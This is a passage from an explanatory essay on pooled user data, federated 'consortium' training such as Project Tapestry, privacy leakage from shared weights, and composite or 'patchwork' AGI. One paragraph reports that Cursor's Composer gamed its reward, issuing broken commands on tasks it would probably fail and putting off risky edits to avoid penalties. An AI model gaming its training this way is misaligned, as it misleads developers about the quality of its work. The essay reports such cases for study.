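Volunteers' work was also a small part of the resulting model's training data. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a training run of 25 million examples, of which the volunteers' examples, used once each, would have made up under one per cent. The developers tried repeating them to raise their share to between 10 and 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, each would appear about 31 times. Most of the other examples came from machine translation, from templates that turn older datasets into requests, and from Cohere's own commercial model.

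Other developers can reuse the data without asking permission. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) uses the parts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, the languages that needed volunteers least. The performance gap between languages also remains. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds that the later TinyAya model still does best in the languages with the most data and does worse than other small models in languages with little or moderate data.

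### Learning from ordinary conversations

Annotation takes effort, so researchers have looked for feedback in conversations that people were having anyway. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded, and collected over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Free access also attracts people and programs with other purposes. A larger edition runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of non-conversational traffic in the later months and used only the data from before September 2024.

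Nobody asked these users to rate the answers, so researchers have to infer what they thought. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found no explicit feedback in 82 per cent, criticism in 17 per cent and praise in 1 per cent. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta and Johns Hopkins University, found that about 36 per cent of follow-ups in the same corpus refined an earlier request or commented on the answer. That is over twice as much feedback as *WildReward* found, probably because the study also counts messages that only clarify a request.

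Jin and colleagues turned such messages into training data in four steps:

1. Find a follow-up that asks for something better, such as more statistics.
2. Have the model rewrite its first answer in the light of that message.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite, y⁺, to the original, y⁻.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no reinforcement learning. It minimises

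loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the conversation so far plus a summary of the user's tastes from earlier chats. The model in training assigns an answer probability π, a frozen copy assigns it π₀, and β sets how sharply the method separates the two answers. The loss falls as the model favours the rewrite more strongly than the frozen copy does.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate rose from 32.5 to 52.0 per cent. But a control version that rewrote its answers without seeing any feedback reached 46.3 per cent, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. The control still trained on real users' requests, so those requests may have contributed more than the feedback did.

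Without filtering, the method gained only 2.5 points. Variety among users also helped, since data from 1,268 people trained a better model than the same amount from ten.

Peng and colleagues used the same conversations to build a reward model. They sorted reactions into levels of satisfaction from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear approval), dropped the ambiguous ones and kept about 186,000. For a new answer, the model estimates the chance that a user's satisfaction y would exceed each level, and adds these up:

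R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three chances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.8. The larger version, with 8 billion weights, scored 69.7 per cent on the hard part of a test designed to mislead reward models with style and length. The best of the conventional reward models in the comparison, some of them far larger, scored 62.8. On another test, the larger version scored 86.0 and the best rival 95.1. Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users always gave a better model. This is good evidence for pooling, because it means that data from a thousand more people adds something that more data from the same people does not.

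The dataset also contained misleading feedback, because users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels of this kind, 0.3 per cent of the total. Without the corrections, a smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising justified refusals fell from 90 to 29 per cent, though its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72 to 97 per cent.

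### Learning from corrections at work

People who must use an AI's output have a strong reason to correct it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a training system built on this idea at Tencent Cloud, where over 10,000 programmers a day used a code-completion tool. When the tool suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text before and after the gap. Once the programmer has finished there, the system treats whatever fills the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this answer to the length of one suggestion, and filters remove passwords and faulty code.

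Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Dong and colleagues also trained the model to make no suggestion when none was needed, which can raise the acceptance rate without making any suggestion better. The share of all code that the AI wrote rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent.

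The main training set had 50,000 examples, which is under two per cent of the about 2.7 million requests the programmers made each day. A well-organised community could plausibly collect as many, at least for one narrow task.

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its model, Composer, on users' reactions almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

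The model also learned to score well without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers caught both problems, but a loose community of contributors would find it harder to do so, because the engineers controlled the whole product and could watch how often the model edited code.

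Users cannot correct errors they cannot see. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of five models collapsed. With an improved judge, four of five stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but their performance had declined by day 60. In another experiment, users saw the conversation but not the database the model was supposed to update. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which a user had thanked the model.

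Programmers notice when code fails to run. But the more a system does work that its users could not do or check themselves, the less their satisfaction reveals about whether the work is right. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach AGI through user feedback.

### Vana and Collective-1

Vana applies pooling to personal records. Many large platforms have to let people export their data. Vana's users put these exports in encrypted storage and assign them to pools, each with its own members and rules. Developers propose a model, and contributors who agree receive a share of it in proportion to how much their data helped. Winn reports over a million users and more than 20 active pools. In the largest example he describes, over 140,000 people contributed Reddit posts, comments and messages for a model that writes Reddit posts.

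Kazlauskas's best argument is that people can combine their own records from companies that will seldom do so themselves, such as Spotify, Reddit and a clothing retailer. Private messages are a harder case, because every conversation has at least one other participant, who may not have agreed to share it.

In March 2025, Vana and Flower Labs, a company that makes software for federated training, announced Collective-1. They called it the first user-owned foundation model, and Kazlauskas promised "data advantages no single company could match". They planned to increase participation tenfold by the end of the year. The model existed by the end of April, when Knight described it in the *Wired* article *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers*. The model had 7 billion weights, and its training data included private messages from X, Reddit and Telegram. Coinlive, a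 cryptocurrency news site, reported that Flower would next train a model of 30 billion weights and then one of almost 100 billion within the year.

Neither of the larger models seems to have appeared under the Collective-1 name, and the companies do not appear to have published test scores for the first model. Without a comparison between versions trained with and without the private messages, nobody can tell whether the messages improved the model. Collective-1 shows that people will hand over intimate data for a promised share in a model, but it does not yet show that the data gives them an advantage.

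### Does user data still add capability?

Labs now have two substitutes for data and feedback from users. They can generate training text with existing models, and they can train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. Checked tasks are an especially strong substitute because a model can learn from them to solve problems that no user has solved.

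Cursor's experience suggests how simulation and user feedback fit together. Its engineers still train Composer mainly in simulated programming environments, which Jackson and colleagues say has worked very well. They add live user feedback because the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Language models can partly simulate users, too. *UserRL* (2025) describes this as a practical and scalable way to train agents, and reports that some of the gains carried over to real people.

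The study by Jin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their method raised average scores on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the feedback came from simulated users. A program generated their complaints from an existing set of 10,000 faulty mathematics solutions in which people had already marked the wrong steps. On two general tests of instruction-following, a reward model that accounted for each user's tastes scored about the same as a generic one, with 77.9 against 77.0 on the first and 64.3 against 64.4 on the second.

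Data from real users seems most useful for questions a program cannot answer: what people want, how they speak in languages with little written material, and how they work inside organisations that publish nothing. Dong and colleagues go much further and suggest that such data could become more important than pretraining on public text. This is still speculation, because their scaling test stopped at 200,000 examples in one programming language.

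### Who gains when more users bring more data

A better product attracts more users, who supply more corrections, which improve the product. Dong and colleagues call this loop a "strategic moat" and expect it to become the main barrier for competitors. If they are right, user data favors whichever company already has the most users, and a collective would have to build a popular product before it could collect much.

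Open weights don't necessarily help the collective here. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly, and could add feedback from its own customers that nobody else can use. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, SpaceX obtained the right in April 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Programmers get a better tool in return for correcting Composer's mistakes, but no share in the company.

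Users are also limited in what they can take elsewhere. OpenAI's terms forbid people to train models on ChatGPT's output, so the Aya team kept the requests from a set of shared ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers with Cohere's model. Jin and colleagues likewise kept only the users' side of WildChat and had Llama rewrite the rest. Feldman and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow as people come to need AI services to stay competitive at work and companies make personal data a condition of using them.

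### The shrinking public web

Meanwhile, web text, the oldest kind of user data, is becoming harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites that feed common training datasets. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. In one year, new robots.txt restrictions closed about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and over 28 per cent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and many older copies of the text remain in use, so the practical loss is smaller than these figures suggest.

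People are also writing less for one another. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with Russian and Chinese equivalents whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the others. Many of the questions now went to a company's chatbot instead, where only the company could learn from them.

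Both trends make pooled data more valuable, but they also make open projects harder to run. Google could pay Reddit $60 million for access to its users' posts, but a volunteer group that relied on free crawling cannot afford such a deal.

### Data as labour, and data strikes

The Reddit deal paid the platform, not the people who wrote the posts. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argued that companies should pay for data as work rather than treat it as a by-product that belongs to whoever collects it. Payment would be fairer, it argued, and would lead people to supply better data. Since one user has no bargaining power against a platform, the paper proposed unions of data workers that could negotiate for their members and call strikes.

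In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data together. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes against film recommendation systems. They found that strikes could put real pressure on a company, because recommendations also get worse for the customers who stay.

One objection is that the payments would be tiny. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time of the Google deal, so an equal split would have given each about 80 cents. Paying per item also encourages people to submit junk or model-written text, and checking submissions costs money. Supporters can reply that the point of a union is control over how companies use the data, and that small payments may still add up to a large sum for a shared project.

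The harder objection is that a developer may not need the strikers' data. A recommendation system needs fresh data about current tastes, but a language model keeps what it has learned from old posts even if they are later deleted. A lab can also replace most strikers with other people, simulated users or tasks whose answers can be checked. Jin and colleagues needed only 1,268 users for their main result, so a strike would have to be nearly universal to deprive a developer of ordinary conversation. Strikers have more leverage when few people can supply the data, as with specialists' working records or a language such as Zulu, for which Aya had only one contributor.

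## The case for joint models whose data stays with its owners

The owners in the strongest position to bargain hold data that nobody else has, and many of them are institutions. Hospitals, ministries, factories and archives keep records that never reached the public web, and the law or commercial caution often stops them from sharing those records. Federated training suits these owners because it trains the model where the records are kept.

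Project Tapestry is an attempt to build frontier models this way. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 and made Turing Award winner Yann LeCun its Chief Science Advisor.

### The argument from unused data

LeCun sees AI as infrastructure, and he thinks infrastructure tends to become open over time. He thinks open weights are not enough, because a few companies still choose the data and the design. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. According to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), he described federated training as one possible way to change this. He calls Tapestry a test of whether frontier AI can be open infrastructure, a more modest claim than some in the project's publicity.

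The Alliance wants countries and institutions to control the AI they use, but it accepts that people will not adopt a locally controlled model that is much weaker than the leading ones. Tapestry therefore needs an advantage over the big labs, and its organisers expect to find it in data. The labs have already trained on the public web. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* cites an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At the Paris workshop, Michitaka Tsuda, who works on data sharing for the Japanese government, argued that organisations hold much of the most valuable data and cannot simply move it to a central training site.

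Joint models could learn from more varied data. A steelworks' maintenance logs, or a ministry's records in a language with few websites, may contain things that a model could not learn from any amount of web text. Variety is a better argument for joint models than volume. Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, put the world's digitised data at roughly 180 zettabytes, far more than the largest training sets contain. But an hour of high-definition video can take up as many bytes as half a billion words, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

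Tapestry's organisers don't expect every owner to accept the same terms. An owner could publish its data, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, or keep it on local computers and return only model updates. An owner could also use the data only in its own version of the model, which the consortium would never see. The design, which the organisers call "N+1", has one shared base model and N local versions, each controlled by its owner.

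### Federated averaging

The standard method for combining local training is federated averaging, which Project Tapestry (2026) traces to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues. A round has three steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current weights, w, to K sites.
2. Site k trains on its own n_k examples and ends with its own weights, w_k.
3. The coordinator averages the results, giving each site influence in proportion to its data:

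w_new = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

If one site has three million documents and another has one million, the first site's weights count for three quarters of the average. The sites can instead send the differences w_k − w, and the coordinator gets the same result by adding their weighted average to the old weights w. DiLoCo's outer step does the same but adds momentum, and Tapestry builds on DiLoCo.

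If each site takes a single step of ordinary gradient descent on all its data before the merge, the average of the new weights is exactly what one computer would have reached with all the data in one place, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. This may not hold when sites take many steps between merges, as they do to make the method practical over long distances.

Tapestry's engineers prefer to call their version "consortium training" because they associate federated learning with millions of phones that each hold a little data. Their version is meant for a few dozen large computing centres, each of which trains the whole model for hundreds or thousands of steps before sharing its results.

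### Why rare merging hurts

An invented case with a single weight shows the problem. Site A's loss is w², so its data favours w = 0. Site B's loss is 4(w − 10)², so its data favours w = 10, and its loss rises four times as steeply away from the best value. The total is

L(w) = w² + 4(w − 10)²

The slope of the total loss, 2w + 8(w − 10), is zero at w = 8, where the loss is 64 + 16 = 80. If each site instead trains until it reaches its own minimum, A returns 0 and B returns 10. Weighting them equally gives an average of 5, where the total loss is 25 + 100 = 125. This average doesn't account for B's loss rising four times as fast as A's at the same distance from its minimum. More rounds of the same kind do not help, because the sites go back to 0 and 10 each time.

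Merging sooner does help. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies A's distance from 0 by 0.9 and B's distance from 10 by 0.6. If the sites take H steps between merges, repeated rounds settle at

w = 10(1 − 0.6^H) / (2 − 0.9^H − 0.6^H)

| Steps between merges (H) | Final weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 7.71 | 80.4 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 85.8 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 5.01 | 124.6 |

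A real model has billions of weights, so training at two sites need not make conflicting changes to the same ones. Merging much less often did little harm to DiLoCo's results, though its nodes all trained on portions of one web collection. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* covers a more extreme case, in which developers fine-tune several specialist models separately and merge them only once, at the end. In experiments with models of 1 to 64 billion weights and up to eight specialists, merging worked better for larger models and for specialists that started from a strong base. It also consistently improved performance on tasks that none of the specialists had trained for. These results support Tapestry's plan to start from an existing open-weight model more than they support pretraining a new one, because fine-tuning changes the weights much less than pretraining does.

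### Keeping each owner's contribution separate

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method in which each data owner trains a separate expert module. These modules can be combined into one model and removed later.

The usual way to combine modules of this sort is a mixture of experts. For each token, a small component called a router gives every expert E_k a share g_k, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

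y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + … + g_K(x)E_K(x)

The mixture combines the experts' outputs and leaves their weights unchanged. In the invented example, A's expert would keep w = 0 and B's would keep w = 10. A router that recognised each site's text perfectly would bring the total loss to zero, which no single value of w can do. However, the model grows with every owner who joins, and somebody has to build a router without seeing all the data together. Experts that never train together also have less chance to learn from each other.

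Separate modules make it much easier for an owner to leave. If an owner withdraws its consent, the operator deletes that owner's expert and divides its share among the rest. Hector Liu of the K2 project argued at the Paris workshop that institutions may need this ability to remove the influence of a particular body of text.

Averaged weights make it hard to remove a contributor's influence, even with a full record of who sent what. The earlier invented case illustrates this, starting from w = 0. In the first round, A sends no change and B sends +10, so the average moves the weight to 5. In the second, A sends −5 and B sends +5, which cancel. If B then leaves and the coordinator subtracts both its contributions, the weight becomes −2.5, whereas A alone would have stayed at 0. A's second update was a reaction to B's first, so it still carries B's influence. Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead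 Tapestry's architecture, has discussed rolling back individual updates, but a clean rollback would mean repeating all the training that came after.

### Project Tapestry's first tests

Tapestry completed its first tests, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen, an Indian national AI programme; Monash University in Australia; and one site each in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, and no training data left its site.

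The AI Alliance reports that, with the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Theory predicts that fewer merges will give a worse result, but this drop is strikingly large compared with DiLoCo's small one. One likely reason is that the sites' data differed more than slices of one web crawl do. Another is that there may have been few merges to begin with, in which case halving them removed much of the exchange between sites. Either way, the result is evidence against assuming that institutions can merge very rarely and still match a model trained in one place.

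Large institutions could merge more often, because even a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about three hours to send at 16 bits per weight over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Uneven hardware may be harder to fix. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one. It finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so it learned little from the Australian data. If the pattern holds in larger groups, the institutions the project most wants to include, those with rare data and modest computers, will have the least influence on the shared model. Waiting for the slowest site would restore the balance but leave expensive machines idle.

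The system coped well with failures. When a partner dropped out, the remaining site carried on with the latest update it had, and no site waited longer than a fixed limit for another. This is useful when the partners have different employers, governments and machines, and nobody can order a broken site back into service.

Other institutions are trying similar arrangements. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained while keeping their data in three separate places. The prototype is good evidence that owners of very sensitive data will take part, at least with partners who work for the same government. In Europe, EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes a plan to train a model of 32 billion weights across several supercomputers, with 800,000 node hours on LUMI.

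### Teaching a model a culture's values

Tapestry's organisers hope that local data will also give each partner a model that reflects its own society. In Milestone Zero, however, further pretraining on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

This finding appears to come from a test by a contributor known as jneums, whose *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (2026) documents eleven runs of it. Most of the runs used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One copy trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as religion, law and family, and another on Arabic articles about subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. Both then answered questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers use to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular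 values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The runs tested whether the first copy moved closer to Egypt's position than the second did.

The fifth run seemed conclusive, with a difference of 0.080, more than seven times its standard deviation. The sixth run used a fresh set of articles, and the difference was −0.008. The earlier margin of error had covered only repeated runs on one set of articles, but results varied far more between sets. jneums then repeated the experiment on four different samples, and the difference was 0.051 ± 0.017 for the base model, which had no chat training. The chat version showed no reliable effect. Even the base model narrowly failed the test jneums had fixed in advance, because its total movement towards Egypt was 0.039 and the threshold was 0.05.

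In the behaviour test, the model wrote what it would do in an everyday situation, and a second model matched its reply to a list of possible actions. The fifth run found no shift, while a later run on the base model found a shift of 0.067. In several runs, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers further than training did. So far, a one-line instruction seems a serious alternative to local training, though each copy was trained on under a million tokens of text and a larger corpus might do better.

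### Does the private data add capability?

The AI Alliance promises "performance no single organization could replicate", but Milestone Zero did not test that promise. Its main findings concern merging, hardware, failures and cultural values. Testing the promise would require training the shared model twice, with and without the partners' private data, and comparing both versions with what each partner could achieve alone. This comparison was not made for Collective-1 either.

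The cultural experiments cannot fill the gap. Wikipedia is public, and Qwen's developers had very probably trained on it already, so the runs measured the effect of extra emphasis on familiar text, not what a model gains from records it has never seen. Peng and colleagues found that data from more people trains a better reward model, which supports the idea that variety matters, but their users were all chatting with the same kind of assistant.

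Tapestry scheduled its second stage, Milestone One, for September to November 2026. In that stage, the project was to move from two sites to many, work out how often unequal sites should merge, and close the gap between a model's survey answers and its behavior. The AI Alliance published its report on Milestone Zero on 10 September and several more posts up to 5 November, but none of them was a report on Milestone One.

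The partners plan to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026, followed by larger runs and use in industry and government in the first half of 2027. They would attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if they have found enough computers, data and money. Common Crawl (2026), whose archive of web pages is a standard source of training text, joined in July and expects handling data responsibly to be a big challenge.

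### What shared weights can reveal

Keeping data at home does not keep it secret, because an update depends on the data that produced it. In the simplest case, one example x passes through a layer that computes y = Wx + b. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Then

gradient for W = g xᵀ
gradient for b = g

Anyone who receives both can recover x exactly by dividing a row of the first by the matching entry of the second, provided that entry isn't zero. Recovery is harder with a batch of many examples, but Project Tapestry cites Zhu and colleagues (2019) and Geiping and colleagues (2020), who reconstructed training data from gradients.

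Tapestry's engineers consider their updates safer because each one combines hundreds or thousands of training steps, which dilutes the trace of any single example. This is plausible, but an update can still reveal which rare words a site's documents contain, however many steps it covers. A language model has an input table with one row for each token. If the model uses a separate table for its output, training changes only the input rows for tokens that occur in the text, apart from a uniform shrinkage that many methods apply. Combining steps also doesn't dilute the trace of a name that recurs in thousands of documents.

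In a small group, one site may also be able to work out another's model. If two sites merge by a plain average, m = (w_A + w_B)/2, then A can calculate B's weights as w_B = 2m − w_A and look for texts that B's model predicts unusually well, a sign that B may have trained on them. Secure aggregation, in which sites add random numbers that cancel in the total, doesn't prevent this. If A sends 7 + r and B sends 5 − r, the coordinator learns only that the sum is 12, but A can subtract its own 7 to get B's 5. The technique becomes useful with more sites, but even then the coordinator can't see individual updates, which makes it harder to reject a bad one.

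Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit. For any possible outcome S of the training,

P(S with a given record) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it) + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, including one patient's record can make any outcome of training at most about 2.7 times as likely. The trainer achieves this by capping each example's influence on the gradient and adding random noise, which usually makes the model worse. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it gives much weaker protection to a company secret that appears in ten thousand documents.

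Choosing how often to merge involves a trade-off between learning and privacy. Milestone Zero favoured frequent merges, but each merge then covers fewer steps and dilutes the data less, and every extra release weakens the privacy guarantee. Tapestry has not yet chosen a compromise. The AI Alliance lists secure aggregation, differential privacy and the analysis of leakage from updates among the guarantees that its security group still has to define.

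Even if updates are perfectly protected, the finished model may still reproduce passages memorised from its training data for anyone who prompts it well. Wampler calls this one of the hard parts of the project and a reason to make evaluation central.

Falcon would avoid the risk by keeping such material out of the weights. In his scheme, the AI queries an owner's documents when it needs them and receives an answer but no copy of them. OpenMined is building a system of this kind for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. An owner can refuse a query or end access at any time, which is impossible once the material is in weights that other people have. But the model never learns from the private documents, so the scheme gives up the main benefit that LeCun and the AI Alliance hope to get from institutional data.

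## The case for general intelligence assembled from separately built systems

Falcon's scheme keeps an owner's documents outside the model and lets the AI request what it needs. A composite system handles skills similarly, passing each task to a separately built system that is good at it. Because contributors don't need fast links between their computers, this version of collective development comes closest to Benkler's modular ideal. Its supporters think enough separately built systems could together amount to general intelligence, even if none is general alone.

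### From a society of mind to AI services

The idea is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that human intelligence comes from many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. In his main example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder can only activate other agents, such as Find, Get and Put, and Put in turn activates agents that move the arm and release the block. Minsky was explaining how a single mind might work, however, and did not propose that different people should build the parts.

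Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar thinking to the AI industry. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. He argues that advances in AI let people automate more human tasks, and that AI research consists of such tasks, so AI will gradually automate its own development, including the development of new services. A collection of services that can produce any further service on request would do what people want from AGI, though no single program in it does everything. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, and in his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) he summarizes the thesis as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

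Drexler thinks wide knowledge doesn't require a general agent. For example, a translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but the task is still to turn one text into another. Services for harder tasks can combine narrower ones, and some services exist only to coordinate others.

One company could own every service in Drexler's scheme, so a system built from separate parts is not necessarily a collective project. Drexler points out that developers of self-driving cars learn fastest when they collect the experience of every car in one place, which favours whoever has the largest fleet.

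### Hyperon, SingularityNET and Sentient

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, wants a system with many parts and many owners. His open-source framework, OpenCog Hyperon, lets logical reasoning, neural networks, a method that evolves programs by trial and error, and other kinds of AI work on one shared store of knowledge, called the Atomspace. Programs in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are entries in the same store, so one method can inspect and rewrite what another has produced. Goertzel hopes for "cognitive synergy", in which one method's partial results help another when it is stuck. Hyperon's parts are much more closely connected than Drexler's services, and contributors have to adopt a common format.

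SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017, is a marketplace where developers can sell AI services for cryptocurrency. He expects the services to eventually buy from each other and develop general intelligence as a network. The marketplace opened in 2019, and the project has also supported public releases of Hyperon and MeTTa. The marketplace shows that strangers can list and buy AI services, but not that services from unrelated developers become more capable together.

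Sentient, a newer venture that raised $85 million in 2024, has announced a network called the GRID, in which many developers' models, agents and data sources would answer a request together. Its most substantial releases of 2025 were open-source tools. One of them, ROMA, splits a task into smaller and smaller parts until agents can handle them, then combines the results. Another, Open Deep Search, adds web search to an existing language model. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, it correctly answered 75.3 per cent of the questions in FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o with search scored almost ten points lower. This is good evidence that open software can compete with a commercial product, but a small team of researchers designed Open Deep Search, so the result does not show how well an open network of contributors would work.

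### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Composite AGI could also appear without anyone setting out to build it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this patchwork AGI, in which general capability appears first in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. They raise the possibility because most safety methods assume a single powerful system.

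They start from the unevenness of current models, which can solve some problems at the level of a PhD and then fail at something trivial. Agents also differ in their tools and instructions, and software that makes an agent better at one kind of work can make it worse at others. A network can send each task to whichever agent suits it. Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and plans the work.
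2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the example, no single agent could produce the report. Dividing the work among agents gets around limits on how much text one model can take in at once, what its developers trained it on, and which tools it can use.

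Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives an example of the diminishing returns. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model and 7 million for the 70-billion-weight version, but the larger one scored only 2.6 points higher on MMLU. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand to produce large numbers of cheap specialists, along with routers that choose between them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. This is a convincing reason for such an economy to exist, but a weaker reason to expect general intelligence from it, because a company that sends its easy tasks to a small model saves money without being able to do anything new.

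Agents also need a way to find and use each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI applications a standard way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets an agent advertise its skills and accept tasks from other agents. Connecting 100 agents to 1,000 tools could take 100,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 1,100 with one, because each agent and tool needs just a single connection to the standard. Tomašev and colleagues think these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network's ability could grow quickly, or jump when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that plans and assigns the work.

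There might be no obvious moment when patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for these signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
- The best groups of agents can handle increasingly complex tasks.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
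- Some agents settle into stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help could make the idea trivial, since a network that can hire experts for tasks that are too difficult for it will rarely fail. They would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow jobs.

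### Do specialists learn exponentially faster?

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, go further and argue that groups of specialists are fundamentally better than a single model. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

They begin with what they call the Average Trap. Let θ be the weights of a single model, θ_k the best weights for task k, and α_k that task's share of the work. The single model's loss is then roughly

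L(θ) ≈ Σ α_k L_k(θ_k) + Σ (α_k / 2)(θ − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ − θ_k)

where H_k describes how steeply the loss on task k rises away from its best weights. The first sum is what perfect specialists would achieve, and the second is the generalist's penalty for compromising. The two sites that had to share one weight in the earlier invented case are a simple instance.

A larger model can avoid this compromise, however. If it has two weights and can recognise which site a text came from, it can keep the best value for each site. The next step of the argument itself assumes that models have enough capacity to fit all their training data. With that much capacity, one set of weights may suit every task, which would remove the penalty.

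That next step concerns data. Suppose that it takes D numbers to describe any possible input, but that the inputs for each of K tasks vary in only d ways. With N training examples, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

one model: N^(−1/D)
K specialists: K · N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4, ten tasks and a trillion examples, the single model's error is about 0.25 and the specialists' is 0.01. The ratio between the two errors grows with N, which is the basis for the claim that specialists are exponentially better.

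The comparison is unfair to the single model because it assumes that the model must learn the whole 20-dimensional space, even though the paper describes every example as lying on one of ten much simpler surfaces. A program that answers each question by copying the answer to the most similar stored example has no specialists or router, yet its error falls just as fast, because the examples near any question are the same ones a specialist would have. If the surfaces lie so close together that the nearest example often belongs to the wrong task, a router will also have trouble telling the tasks apart. The exponential advantage therefore holds only over a learner that does not use the structure of its data, and there is no good reason to think that this describes large language models.

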